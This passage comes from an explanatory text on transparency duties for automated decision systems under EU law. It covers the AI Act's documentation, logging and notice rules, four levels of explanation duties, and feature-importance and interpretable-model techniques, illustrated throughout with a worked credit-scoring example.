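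Some tests do not need real people's data. An expert can enter two invented applicants who differ only in their years at address and compare the results, even if the model is a black box. Measuring how many real newcomers the lender refuses does require real data, but totals such as 60 of 100 and 120 of 400 are enough, and they reveal much less about any individual than the records would. Grant and Wischik would probably reply that a suspicious claimant has no reason to trust totals, or a datasheet, that the defendant compiled. They imagine a firm that says it trained its model on data about bus use in Sheffield, and a claimant's lawyer who asks for more. This is a fair objection, especially in common-law courts, where the parties have more control over the evidence. Somebody independent should therefore check the lender's figures, but that person does not have to be the claimant.

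Privacy law does not forbid disclosure outright either. In *CRIF*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called for balancing access against the rights of others. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it left that balancing to the authority or court, which can look at the third-party data itself. Grant and Wischik think inspection in a protected facility is more promising than anonymisation, but they object that the people in the data have not necessarily agreed to it. The CJEU did not require their agreement.

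Their case against anonymisation is stronger. They cite Narayanan and Shmatikov, who showed that a little background knowledge about a person was enough to find that person's record, with high probability, in a supposedly anonymous Netflix data set. They also compare anonymised data to an anonymous jury, whose members the parties cannot check for prejudice. The comparison is imperfect, because an expert looking for bias in thousands of old loans needs to know which borrowers were recent immigrants, but not their names.

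But the lender's records may not identify recent immigrants. The table has columns for income, missed payments, debt, years at address and repayment, but none for migration. The newcomer could obtain every record that went into the model and still be unable to compare recent immigrants with everyone else. Grant and Wischik cite Žliobaitė and Custers, who argue that even an organisation checking its own model probably needs sensitive data to tell whether the model discriminates.

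The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow such checks. The new Article 4a, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including anonymised or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), would not work. They must not share the sensitive data with other parties, and must delete them by the time they have corrected the bias. The lender could therefore test whether its formula disadvantages an ethnic group, but Article 4a appears to bar it from giving a claimant the sensitive data behind the result.

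## Transparency of the system

The system is everything around the learned model: its purpose, the developers' design choices, the cut-off, the tests, the logs, any human review, and how much the score counts in the final decision. The applicant cannot find most of this in her file or in the lender's old loan records.

The AI Act contains the most detailed European rules on disclosing information about the system. Regulators receive more of this information than anyone else, while the people affected by the system's decisions receive the least.

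### Who receives what

The table lists what a full account of the loan system would contain and who gets each item under the Act. It covers a case in which a specialist firm built the formula and sold it to the lender, so the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. It leaves out Article 86, which gives some people a right to an explanation on request.

| Information | Regulator | Deployer | Affected person | Public |
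|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Technical documentation | Instructions for use | Short notice | Database |
| Design choices and the reasons for them | Technical documentation | No general duty | No duty | Brief description of the operating logic |
| Accuracy and known limits | Documentation, with test reports | Instructions for use | No separate duty | Instructions, through the database |
| Logs | On request | Keeps them | No duty | No duty |
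| Planned human oversight | Technical documentation | Instructions for use | No separate duty | Instructions, through the database |
| How often reviewers overrule the score | If it asks | Has the records | No duty | No duty |

### Technical documentation

A provider must write technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market, and must keep that documentation up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

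The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the provider has to describe in the technical documentation, including the general logic of the system, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise for. What a system optimises for can change whom it favours. A scoring model trained to predict repayment would favour customers who pay on time, whereas one trained to maximise profit might favour customers who pay late and run up fees.

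Annex IV also requires the provider to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" again means features, an official would learn from the documentation that missed payments count heavily in the loan formula. That is information about the decision model, so the documentation would go beyond system transparency. The annex does not make clear whether the provider must state the weights or can give a rough ranking of the features.

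The provider must also document its tests, including the metrics it used, any potentially discriminatory impacts, and the accuracy for particular groups. It has to explain why its metrics suit the system, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose the firm runs the formula on 1,000 past borrowers, 900 of whom repaid their loans. With a cut-off of 350, the formula would have approved 840 of the borrowers who repaid and refused 60 of the 100 who did not. That makes 900 correct decisions, an accuracy of 90 per cent, which is the same accuracy a lender would have achieved by approving everybody.

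The formula is still useful to the lender because it cuts the number of bad loans from 100 to 40. However, it also refuses 60 people who would have repaid, which is half of everyone it refuses. The firm ought to mention that the old records used in the test cover only people who got a loan, so they do not show whether applicants rejected earlier would have repaid.

A provider can measure all this for a black-box model too, since the measurements require only the inputs, predictions and outcomes. It could therefore produce thorough test reports on a neural network without being able to explain why the applicant scored 330. Article 11 also gives the applicant no right to read those reports.

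The firm's documentation may also leave out part of the system. If the lender chose the cut-off of 350 after buying the formula, the firm might not know it. Article 27 partly fills this gap. Under it, a lender must evaluate the effects on fundamental rights before using AI to assess creditworthiness, which includes describing its own procedure and human oversight. The lender must send the results to the authority but does not have to send them to applicants.

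### Logs

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. For the refused applicant, a useful log entry would contain the time, the version of the formula, her four inputs and her score of 330.

The version matters if somebody later disputes the result. If the firm raised the weight of a year at the same address from 5 points to 15 the week after her refusal, an expert who tested the new formula would get 350 and wrongly conclude that the lender should have approved her. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of training material on AI and data protection, warns of the same problem with documentation. In its example, a hospital changes the model in a diagnostic tool without updating the documents, so the regulator orders safeguards that do not fit the new model.

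*Article 12*, as reproduced on the website RGPD, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It does not list explaining a decision to the person concerned. An expert could still work out the reasons for the loan formula's score from the logged inputs, but could not do so from the same entry for a neural network.

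According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law requires. The log entry about the applicant is also personal data, so she should be able to get it through her right of access under the GDPR, even though the AI Act does not entitle her to it.

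A technically complete log can still omit the human part of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and poor oversight, which a record of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors does not capture. For example, a log might show that a loan officer opened the applicant's file at 14:02 and refused the loan at 14:03, but not whether the officer considered anything except the score.

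### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents, including the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, providers must also state how the system performs for particular groups.

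For the loan formula, the firm might have to warn that it trained the model in years of low interest rates and that more borrowers with a given score may default when rates rise. It might also have to say that the training data contained few people who had recently moved. A lender that read this could then have a loan officer check newcomers' applications rather than rely on their scores.

Interpreting an output is different from explaining it. Suppose the instructions state that 15 out of 100 past borrowers with scores between 325 and 349 failed to repay. The lender would know what a score of 330 means, but not why a particular applicant got it. Article 13 requires information on the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider can therefore sell a black-box model that meets the other requirements.

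The recital behind Article 13 goes further than the article. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* page, deployers should be able to understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are. Recitals are not legally binding, but a lender could cite this one if a supplier gave it only a score and an accuracy figure. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques for providing the information Article 13 requires. If a lender received explanations of individual scores from such techniques, it could pass them on, but Article 13 does not require it to.

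### Notices and the public database

Article 26(11) requires deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III to inform people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The lender must therefore notify the applicant even if the system only assists a loan officer who takes the final decision.

*Recital 93* adds that the notice should state the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Two sentences on the application form could cover this. The applicant would learn that software helps assess her creditworthiness and that she can ask for an explanation, but not that missed payments affect the assessment or that her score is 330.

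Employers must likewise inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If the lender introduced software to rate its loan officers, it would have to tell them in advance, though Article 26 does not require it to disclose the criteria.

Anyone can consult the EU database of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, the public entries must be easy to navigate and machine-readable. Article 71 has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71* page, but the duties on documentation, logs, instructions and notices start in December 2027 for systems like the loan model.

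The provider's entry must describe the system's purpose and, briefly, its inputs and operating logic. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page also requires electronic instructions for use, which contain the system's expected accuracy and known limits. Anyone can therefore read this information for a credit-scoring model, although the provider wrote the instructions for its business customers. Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control do not submit instructions, and they register the systems in a secure section closed to the public, as set out in RGPD's *Article 49*.

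The applicant may have trouble finding the right entry, however. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, public authorities must register their use of a system, but private deployers need not. If ten banks bought the same system, the database would list its seller but not the banks. Article 26(11) also does not require the lender's notice to name the system, so she would have to ask the lender which one it used. Even the right entry would contain nothing about her refusal.

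### A reviewer for scores from 325 to 349

Suppose the lender's software still approves every application with at least 350 points but now refuses only those below 325, and a reviewer decides the rest. In one year the lender receives 5,000 applications. The software approves 3,000 and refuses 1,500, and the reviewer approves 20 of the remaining 500. The applicant with 330 points is one of the 480 people the reviewer turns down.

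Her data and the formula are the same as before. She cannot learn from them that a score of 330 no longer means automatic refusal, that a person could have approved her application, or that this person approves only 4 per cent of such applications.

Under the old procedure, she had to gain 20 points or get her data corrected. Now she can also send the reviewer evidence the formula does not use, such as a new employment contract or a letter from her bank accepting blame for the missed payment. If the lender told her that most of the 20 successful applicants had a guarantor, she would know to look for one.

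She can also judge the lender's description of its procedure. The lender could truthfully write that "experienced staff review borderline applications", even though the score and the cut-off determine nearly every result. If it had refused everyone scoring below 350 without any review, only 20 of the 5,000 results (0.4 per cent) would have been different.

The approval rate could be low because the reviewer just follows the score, or because the 480 really were bad risks. To find out, the lender could have reviewers assess 100 files from the same band without seeing the scores. If they approved 30 files, compared with 4 when they could see the scores, the score would probably be influencing their judgement. If they approved 4 either way, they would seem to be reaching similar conclusions from the files. The result is also relevant to whether her refusal counts as solely automated under the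 GDPR.

Article 26 requires the lender to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not require the lender to run this experiment or to tell applicants how often reviewers disagree with the score.

Review can also introduce discrimination that the firm would not detect by testing its formula, because review happens after the formula is applied. Suppose 100 of the 500 people in the band are recent immigrants, including the man with 335 points, and the reviewer approves one of them and 19 of the other 400. The approval rates are 1 per cent and almost 5 per cent. With so few approvals, a gap at least this large to the immigrants' disadvantage would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, so a court would want several years of records.

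### Secrecy and the choice of recipients

Scholars disagree about whether the Act sends this information to the right people. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents themselves, from communication, in which an organisation describes them. An organisation that communicates can choose what to mention, and outsiders cannot check its account. They argue that the Act, as the Commission proposed it, relied on communication and reinforced it with secrecy rules, so that information reached only a closed circle.

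The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is one example. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and authorities took thousands of children into foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

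Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw documents can be hard to use and that disclosure alone does not make anyone accountable. They answer that journalists, academics and campaign groups can read the documents on behalf of the people affected. The reviewer example supports their argument, because a sentence about experienced staff is communication, and readers need the figures of 500 and 20 to see how little the review changes.

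Organisations have reasons for secrecy. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* mentions a student who could evade a university's cheating detector if he knew how it worked, and a competitor who could copy a pricing model at a fraction of the cost. To address such concerns, the AI Act gives authorities extensive access but binds them to confidentiality. This arrangement is sensible for source code but harder to defend for the number of applications a reviewer approves, since disclosing that number would not help a fraudster or a competitor much.

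The final Act is somewhat more open than this criticism suggests, since the instructions for use of many systems will be public. But providers write these instructions themselves, and the test reports behind them stay with the authorities. The 2026 amendments also shortened the public entries for systems in the Annex III areas that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Providers must still name the exemption they rely on and give authorities their full assessment on request. The European Union defended the change as more proportionate.

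Söderlund's doctoral thesis, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (2025), compares what individuals and oversight bodies can find out under the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. She concludes that individuals' rights remain relevant but are insufficient on their own, and that enforcement depends above all on effective transparency towards oversight bodies.

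She has a strong case where harm shows up only across many decisions. The newcomer with 335 points sees one refusal, while an authority with the lender's records can see 500 and compare the groups. The authority can also employ people who can read a test report.

But Söderlund warns that the result depends on whether authorities are independent of political and industry pressure, take enforcement seriously and have enough resources. The 2026 amendments strengthened one such authority, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it can question staff during inspections. Its remit mainly covers systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and systems in very large online platforms, so it would not supervise the loan formula. The European Union promised it adequate resources, subject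 to the normal budget procedure, so politicians will still decide the amount.

Individuals also know things that an authority does not. An official who studied all 5,000 applications would have no reason to suspect that one missed payment belonged to a different person with the same name, but the applicant would notice at once. Even if the official found the system unlawful and ordered the lender to fix it, the applicant would still not have her loan. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* says, in connection with the GDPR, that information gives people like her a basis for deciding whether to contest the decision.

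Authorities also need individuals to tell them what to investigate. The AI Act allows people to complain to a market surveillance authority, but someone who does not know that a reviewer exists is unlikely to complain that the review is a formality, and giving regulators more information does not change that.

The applicant needs to know whether a person decided her case, what that person could see, and how often such reviews end in approval. The lender could answer these questions from its own records when it sends the refusal, without giving her the technical documentation or revealing the formula or anyone else's data. Articles 11 to 13 and 26 do not require the lender to do so.

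## Transparency of the decision model: four levels of disclosure

The applicant could know who reviewed her application and still have no idea how her data became a score of 330. Laws that address this differ in how much explanation they require. Bibal and colleagues sort the duties on private firms into four levels, from naming a few features to disclosing the entire model.

| Level | Legal text | What it would reveal about the loan model |
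|---|---|---|
| Main features | Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a; Regulation 2019/1150, Article 5 | Income and missed payments count most |
| All features | Belgian insurance law, Article 46; "criteria relied on" in the EU data protection guidelines | Income, missed payments, debt ratio, years at address |
| Combination of features | "Rationale behind" in the same guidelines | 300 + 120 − 40 − 60 + 10 = 330, which is below 350 |
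| Whole model | MiFID II, the EU directive on financial markets, Article 17(2) | The formula and the cut-off |

Only the data protection guidelines concern a lender's decision about a loan. The other texts cover online platforms, insurance and securities trading, and the Consumer Rights Directive expressly excludes financial services. For those texts, the loan model only illustrates how much a level of disclosure would reveal.

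### The main features

Both texts at the first level concern the order in which websites list offers. Article 6a of the Consumer Rights Directive, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), covers online marketplaces. When someone searches a marketplace for headphones, the marketplace must tell them the main parameters that determine the order of the results, and their relative importance. This information is general and must be directly accessible from the page with the offers.

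Regulation 2019/1150 protects businesses that sell through online platforms. According to Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking*, platforms' terms and conditions must state the main ranking parameters and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must publish a description of their main parameters in plain language.

Neither text explains how to tell a main parameter from a minor one. The loan formula is a weighted sum, but comparing its weights does not identify the main parameters. Income has the smallest weight, 0.05, only because the lender measures it in euros. If the lender measured it in thousands of euros, the weight would be 50 and every applicant would get the same score as before.

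Bibal and colleagues therefore put the features on a common scale before ranking them. One way is to multiply each weight by the feature's typical spread, the amount by which applicants usually differ on it. The table omits minus signs because only the size of the effect matters here.

| Feature | Weight | Typical spread | Scaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 0.05 | 1,000 euros | 50 |
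| Missed payments | 40 | 1 payment | 40 |
| Years at address | 5 | 5 years | 25 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 2 | 10 percentage points | 20 |

Income moves from last place to first, and missed payments come second. A lender that had to disclose its two main features would name these and omit years at address, the feature that disadvantages recent immigrants. First-level disclosure is therefore a poor tool for finding indirect discrimination.

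The ranking also depends on who applies. If the lender used the same formula but served only the staff of one hospital, whose incomes typically differed by 400 euros, the scaled weight of income would fall to 20 and income would tie for last place.

A general ranking can also mislead someone about her own case. A customer who earns 2,600 euros, has no missed payments, has a debt ratio of 25 per cent and has spent six years at his address scores 410, which is 80 points more than the applicant. Her missed payment accounts for 40 of those points, years at address for 20, and income and debt for 10 each. Income is the most important feature in general but explains only an eighth of this gap. Bibal and colleagues read Article 6a as covering the model as a whole and not particular decisions, so it does not require this second calculation.

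#### What platforms have to add

Article 5 requires more than a list of parameter names. The European Commission's *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020) call for at least a "second layer" of explanation, and suggest that a platform could describe the internal thought process it used to identify its main parameters. The guidelines, which are not binding, also warn that giving users too much information may in effect give them none.

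When a company explains its thought process, it gives information about the system. If the lender explained that it penalises missed payments heavily because borrowers who had missed one defaulted twice as often, the applicant would learn why the lender considers the weight reasonable, but she would not need that to calculate her score. Article 5 thus combines decision-model transparency with some system transparency.

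"Parameters" also has a broader meaning here than "features", which is how Bibal and colleagues translate it. The regulation's recitals, published on EUR-Lex, count general criteria, processes and mechanisms for demoting an offer as parameters. They give the influence of human editors as one possible example, and require platforms to explain whether businesses can pay for a better position. If a booking site's staff could move a hotel down the list by hand, the site might have to disclose this even though the learned model would have no feature for it.

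Platforms do not have to reveal their algorithms or the detailed workings of their rankings. But commercial interests never justify refusing to disclose the main parameters, and a platform must base its description on actual data about how relevant those parameters are.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would repeal the regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Consumers' right to know the main parameters is in a separate directive.

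#### Ranking the features of a black box

Engineers cannot identify the main features from a neural network's weights, but they can measure each feature's importance by experiment. The usual method is permutation importance, in which they randomly shuffle one feature's values among a set of test cases, run the model again and measure how much worse its predictions become.

Suppose a lender's neural network decides 900 of 1,000 past cases correctly. The engineers shuffle the number of missed payments among the borrowers, and the network decides only 840 correctly. They then restore the real numbers and shuffle years at address instead, and the network decides 885 correctly. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points in the first test and 1.5 in the second, so missed payments are four times as important as years at address on this measure.

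Bibal and colleagues describe a version of this for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. Each tree learns from only part of the data, so engineers can test it on the rest. The same idea works for any model, including one that engineers can use but not inspect.

Permutation importance can understate how much overlapping features matter. If the network used both years at address and years with the current electricity supplier, it could rely on one when the engineers shuffled the other. Both would then rank low, although together they might matter a lot. Researchers call a feature weakly relevant if it adds information only when certain others are missing.

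The method also measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy, which differs from how much it influences decisions. For example, shuffling years at address might lead the network to approve 20 reliable borrowers it had refused and refuse 20 reliable borrowers it had approved. It would still decide 900 cases correctly, so the feature's importance would be zero, but 40 people would have a different result. An applicant who reads that a feature is unimportant will probably conclude that it does not affect who gets a loan. To support that conclusion, the engineers would have to count changed decisions instead.

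For some models a ranking of inputs is useless even if it is correct. An insurer might use a neural network to assess damage from photographs, where each input is one pixel. Bibal and colleagues note that the interesting features are the patterns the network forms internally, and that extracting them is a hard research problem. The visual techniques they mention highlight the influential parts of an image, but only for one decision at a time.

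### All the features

At the second level, the organisation names every feature it used in a decision. Bibal and colleagues give the example of Article 46 of the Belgian insurance law of 2014, which requires insurers to tell each customer, individually and in an understandable way, which segmentation criteria determined the price and the extent of the cover. Segmentation means dividing customers into groups with different risks, for example by age. Insurers must also disclose criteria that could affect the policy later.

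The other example is the phrase "criteria relied on" in the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018. Bibal and colleagues take "criteria" to mean all the features.

For the loan, this disclosure is a list naming four factors. The applicant would learn that the number of years at her address counted, which first-level disclosure might have left out. She would not learn whether a long stay helped or harmed her, or that the lender took off 40 points for the missed payment.

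A complete list of features lets the reader check for those that the law forbids and for possible proxies, but a feature's name may not show what data it is based on. For example, if the lender uses a score bought from a credit agency, a complete list would include "external credit score" without showing what the agency calculated it from.

Which features count as "used" depends on the kind of model. A weighted sum uses every feature whose weight is not zero. This includes missed payments even for someone who has none, because a clean record avoids a deduction from the score. A decision tree uses only the features on the person's own path. If the tree began by refusing everyone with more than two missed payments, the lender would have to list only missed payments for a person refused at that point, and could leave out income.

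The Belgian law also does not fit entirely within the second level. When an insurer proposes to change the price or cover because the customer's risk has changed, it must justify the proposal with the data and criteria it used to assess the change. A customer told only that "age, address and claims" were relevant could reasonably object that the insurer had not justified its proposal.

#### Thousands of features

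A weighted sum with 3,000 features also has a complete list, but nobody could use the list. The lender could group the features under headings such as "payment history", but this would hide the details that a person would want to check. The lender could instead train a model with fewer features.

Lasso, a technique from 1996, does this during training. It chooses the weights that

minimise (1/2n) × Σᵢ (tᵢ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ × Σⱼ |wⱼ|

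Here n is the number of past cases, tᵢ is the known outcome of case i, and xᵢⱼ is that case's value for feature j. The starting value is w₀, and wⱼ is the weight of feature j. The first part of the expression measures the model's errors. The second part is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and the developer sets its strength, λ (lambda). If λ is zero, Lasso is ordinary least-squares fitting. As λ rises, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the errors enough to offset the penalty, and the other weights become exactly zero.

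If the features are on a common scale and uncorrelated, lasso moves each weight towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. Suppose that, without a penalty, the lender's training records would give the scaled weights in the table above (50, 40, 25 and 20). With λ at 22, the weights become 28 for income, 18 for missed payments, 3 for years at address and 0 for debt. With λ at 30, they become 20, 10, 0 and 0.

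The lender would therefore have to list three features in one case and two in the other. In the second case, newcomers would no longer lose points for having moved recently. A seemingly technical setting can thus determine both how long the explanation is and whether the model uses a suspicious feature. The shorter formula will usually fit the old loans less well.

A neural network has no equally direct equivalent of a zero weight. Its developers know which inputs they gave it, so they can always list them, and they can perturb each one to see whether the result changes. With thousands of inputs, they will probably find that most have some small effect. The lender could name them all and comply with the letter of a second-level duty, but such a list would hardly meet the GDPR's requirement that information be concise and intelligible.

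### How the features combined

At the third level, the organisation shows how the features together produced the particular result. The applicant sees how her points add up to 330 and how that compares with the 350 she needed. She can now tell that her debts lowered her score by 60 points and her missed payment by 40, and that four more years at her address would have added the 20 points she lacked.

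Bibal and colleagues find this level in the guidelines' phrase "the rationale behind". The Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention of 2018, which is not in their four-level table, supports it more clearly. As quoted by de Streel and colleagues, the convention gives people a right to know "the reasoning underlying data processing" when the results are applied to them. The explanatory report uses credit scoring as its example and states that people should learn the logic that led to a yes or a no, "and not simply information on the decision itself". A list of four features would not be enough, because it would be the same for the customers who got a yes.

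Interpretable models provide third-level explanations without further work. With a decision tree, the lender can show a person only the path that led to her decision, which is a small part of the model. The loan formula reveals more, because the points for each feature disclose the weights, which are nearly all of the model. A lender that wanted to protect its model could therefore meet a third-level duty and disclose less by choosing a tree.

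A sum with 3,000 terms is an exact explanation, but it is too long for people to read. Lasso helps here as well. It penalises the size of the weights, which is a workable substitute for limiting the number of features, the developer's real aim. Bibal and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, the supersparse linear integer model (SLIM), which minimises the number of features directly. This is a much harder calculation, and SLIM makes it manageable by allowing only whole-number weights from a fixed set. The resulting models resemble a points score that a clerk could add up on paper, and Bibal and colleagues report that they are about as accurate as classical models. The loan formula would have the form of a SLIM model if the lender counted income in hundreds of euros, because its weights would then be 5, 40, 2 and 5.

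For a neural network, the lender would need a post-hoc explanation. One technique, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's decisions on cases similar to the applicant's. The simple model might show that, for cases like hers, each missed payment lowers the chance of approval and a higher income raises it. The network may behave quite differently for other cases.

*Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) presents such techniques as a way to gain insight into a black box at the third level. It is less certain that they satisfy a duty to give the rationale. The loan formula's sum produced the refusal, while LIME's sum comes from a second model that the lender never used to make decisions. This approximation can be unreliable, and a court that wanted the real reasons could reject it.

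### The whole model

At the fourth level, the organisation makes the entire model understandable. The lender would disclose the formula and the cut-off, so the recipient could work out the result for any applicant, real or hypothetical.

This level excludes black-box models, according to Bibal and colleagues. A local explanation is not enough, because it covers only one decision and similar cases, and publishing a neural network's weights would not make the network understandable. Some other models have no compact formula to publish. For example, a model might compare each new applicant with stored records of past borrowers, so disclosing it in full would mean disclosing those people's data.

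The legal example is Article 17(2) of MiFID II, reproduced in *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*. It applies to algorithmic trading, in which software decides when and how to place orders for shares and other securities. A regulator can require a firm to describe its trading strategies, its trading parameters or limits, its main controls and its tests. The regulator can also ask at any time for more information about the firm's algorithmic trading and the systems used for it. Bibal and colleagues conclude that firms must be able to provide an interpretable model.

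The article does not seem to require that much. Under its first paragraph, firms must have resilient systems with enough capacity, set limits, and prevent erroneous orders and disorderly markets. The information in the second paragraph, most of which concerns the system, lets a regulator check whether they do.

The word "parameters" is again misleading. The article refers to the "trading parameters or limits to which the system is subject", which suggests restrictions on the software, such as a maximum order size, rather than the numbers that training adjusts or the features of a model. The equivalent for the lender would be a rule that its software may not approve more than a million euros of loans a day, which would not help explain a score of 330.

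The duty to describe a strategy is also modest. A firm might state that its software buys shares that have fallen sharply within a minute and sells them when they recover. This gives a regulator an idea of what the software is doing, but not enough detail to reproduce a single order. According to *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*, an earlier draft would have required firms to submit such descriptions at least once a year. Under the final text, firms have to provide them only when the regulator asks.

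Supervisors have concentrated on controls too. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing for national supervisors that focuses on governance, testing, outsourcing and checks before orders go out (ESMA, 2026). CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not binding. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series*, ESMA had earlier proposed that high-frequency traders keep records naming the person in charge of each algorithm and describing the algorithm's nature and main controls. Describing an algorithm's nature discloses much less than the whole model.

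The power to ask for further information is the best argument for Bibal and colleagues' reading, because the article does not list what a regulator may request. A regulator could presumably demand the model's code and weights. But a firm trading with a neural network could hand over both, along with its test results, and Article 17(2) does not require that the regulator then be able to understand how the network reaches each decision. The provision is better read as a duty of system transparency that a regulator can extend to the model. If so, none of the texts in the four-level table clearly requires an organisation to use an interpretable model.

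### Problems with the four levels

One sentence in the guidelines on automated decisions causes a similar difficulty, because Bibal and colleagues place it on two levels. If "criteria" and "rationale" are technical terms, the "or" between them lets the lender choose which to disclose. It could give the applicant the names of the four features without the sum that combines them.

The rest of the passage, as quoted by de Streel and colleagues, makes this unlikely because it requires information "sufficiently comprehensive for the data subject to understand the reasons for the decision". The applicant would not understand why she was refused if she were told only "income, missed payments, debt ratio, years at address". The authorities probably used both expressions loosely to mean the main reasons, and expected more than a list but less than a full calculation. De Streel and colleagues also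 suggest that the vocabulary is inaccurate. According to the same passage, controllers do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, which counts against a fourth-level duty.

On this reading, a good answer to the applicant might be that her missed payment and high debt ratio brought her score below the level the lender requires. This answer names two of the four features, shows that they lowered her score and connects them to the result, but leaves out the points. It is more useful to her than the second level and less complete than the third, so it fits neither.

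A higher level may also omit information that a lower one includes. The first level gives the relative importance of features, which the second does not. Someone told that income and missed payments count most learns something she could not get from an unordered list of all four features. An organisation that moved from the first level to the second could therefore leave people worse informed in one respect.

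The levels also mix general information with information about one decision. Article 6a concerns the whole ranking, while the sum that gives 330 concerns one person. The fourth level is general, and the applicant also needs her own data to calculate her score from the formula. Some useful explanations fit none of the levels. The statement that she would have got the loan with 400 euros more in monthly income does not list all the features or show how they combined, but it may be what she most wants to know.

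These problems make the scheme an unreliable guide to what lawmakers meant. It is more useful as a list of questions for anyone who drafts or interprets a duty. A legislator who writes "main parameters" should decide whether that means naming two parameters or ranking them, whether the ranking is for everybody or for one person, and whether the reader also needs to know the direction of each parameter's effect. Otherwise engineers will decide, and they are likely to choose whatever their software already produces.

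### The case for interpretable models

An organisation can avoid most of these difficulties by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than black boxes explained afterwards. As Bibal and colleagues summarise her argument, the loss of accuracy can be marginal, and users gain a model they can understand and trust.

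The High-Level Expert Group on AI took a different view in its guidelines of the same year. It expected that developers might have to trade off accuracy against explainability. Where a black box made explanation impossible, it accepted other measures, such as traceability and auditing, as long as the system as a whole respected fundamental rights.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the trade-off depends on the level of disclosure. De Streel and colleagues find that most models, including black boxes, can meet the weakest requirements, and that the trade-off arises mainly at the strongest level. For example, a marketplace that has to name its main parameters can still use a neural network. Rudin's argument matters most where the law requires the actual calculation or the person affected demands it.

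The loss of accuracy may be small in lending, because the columns of a loan table, such as income and missed payments, already mean something, and a weighted sum can use them directly. A model that works with photographs has to build its own features out of pixels, which a simple formula could not do. But this is an expectation about a type of data, and Rudin claims only that the loss can be marginal, not that it always is. Both kinds of model have also changed since 2019, so a lender should measure the loss on its own records.

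To do so, it could train a formula and a neural network on the same old loans and test both on 1,000 other borrowers. Suppose the formula gets 900 right and the network 910. They disagree on 60 borrowers, and the network is right on 35 of them and the formula on 25. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise by chance about one time in four, so the lender would have no sound basis for claiming that it needs the black box.

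With a much larger test, a gap of one percentage point could prove real. The lender would then have to decide whether ten more correct decisions per thousand are worth the loss of a readable rule. It should also look at which decisions improve, since the extra ten might be bad loans refused or good customers accepted, and applicants might value these differently from the lender.

A readable rule also helps the lender find mistakes. If an error in the old records had given missed payments a positive weight, anyone who looked at the formula would notice that it rewarded people for not paying. The same mistake could remain in a neural network until somebody happened to test for it.

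Organisations keep their models secret because they fear copying and manipulation. Those fears are reasons not to publish a model, but a lender can use a formula without publishing it, explain individual decisions from it and show the full formula only to a regulator. The fears are a stronger objection to third-level explanations, which reveal the weights of a simple formula. Still, most of the loan formula's features are hard to fake, and a customer who raises her score by paying her bills on time is doing what the lender wants.

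Interpretability does not make a model fair. The loan formula is easy to read, yet it gives fewer points to applicants who moved recently. Its readability does let a critic see the weight for years at address and ask the lender to defend it.

EU law has not adopted Rudin's position as a general rule, even for the AI Act's high-risk systems. de Streel and colleagues recognised in 2020 that this would be the real choice for legislators, because the level of explanation they require determines which models organisations can use. A third-level duty would still allow neural networks, but it would make them more expensive to use than simple formulas. A lender with a formula could send every refused applicant the calculation for her case at almost no expense, while a lender with a network would have to build a separate explanation method and be ready to defend it in court.

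## Explaining one decision of a black-box model

Suppose again that the lender uses a neural network instead of its formula, and that the network also gives the applicant 330 points. When she asks why, the engineers run the network on other inputs and base their explanation on how the results differ.

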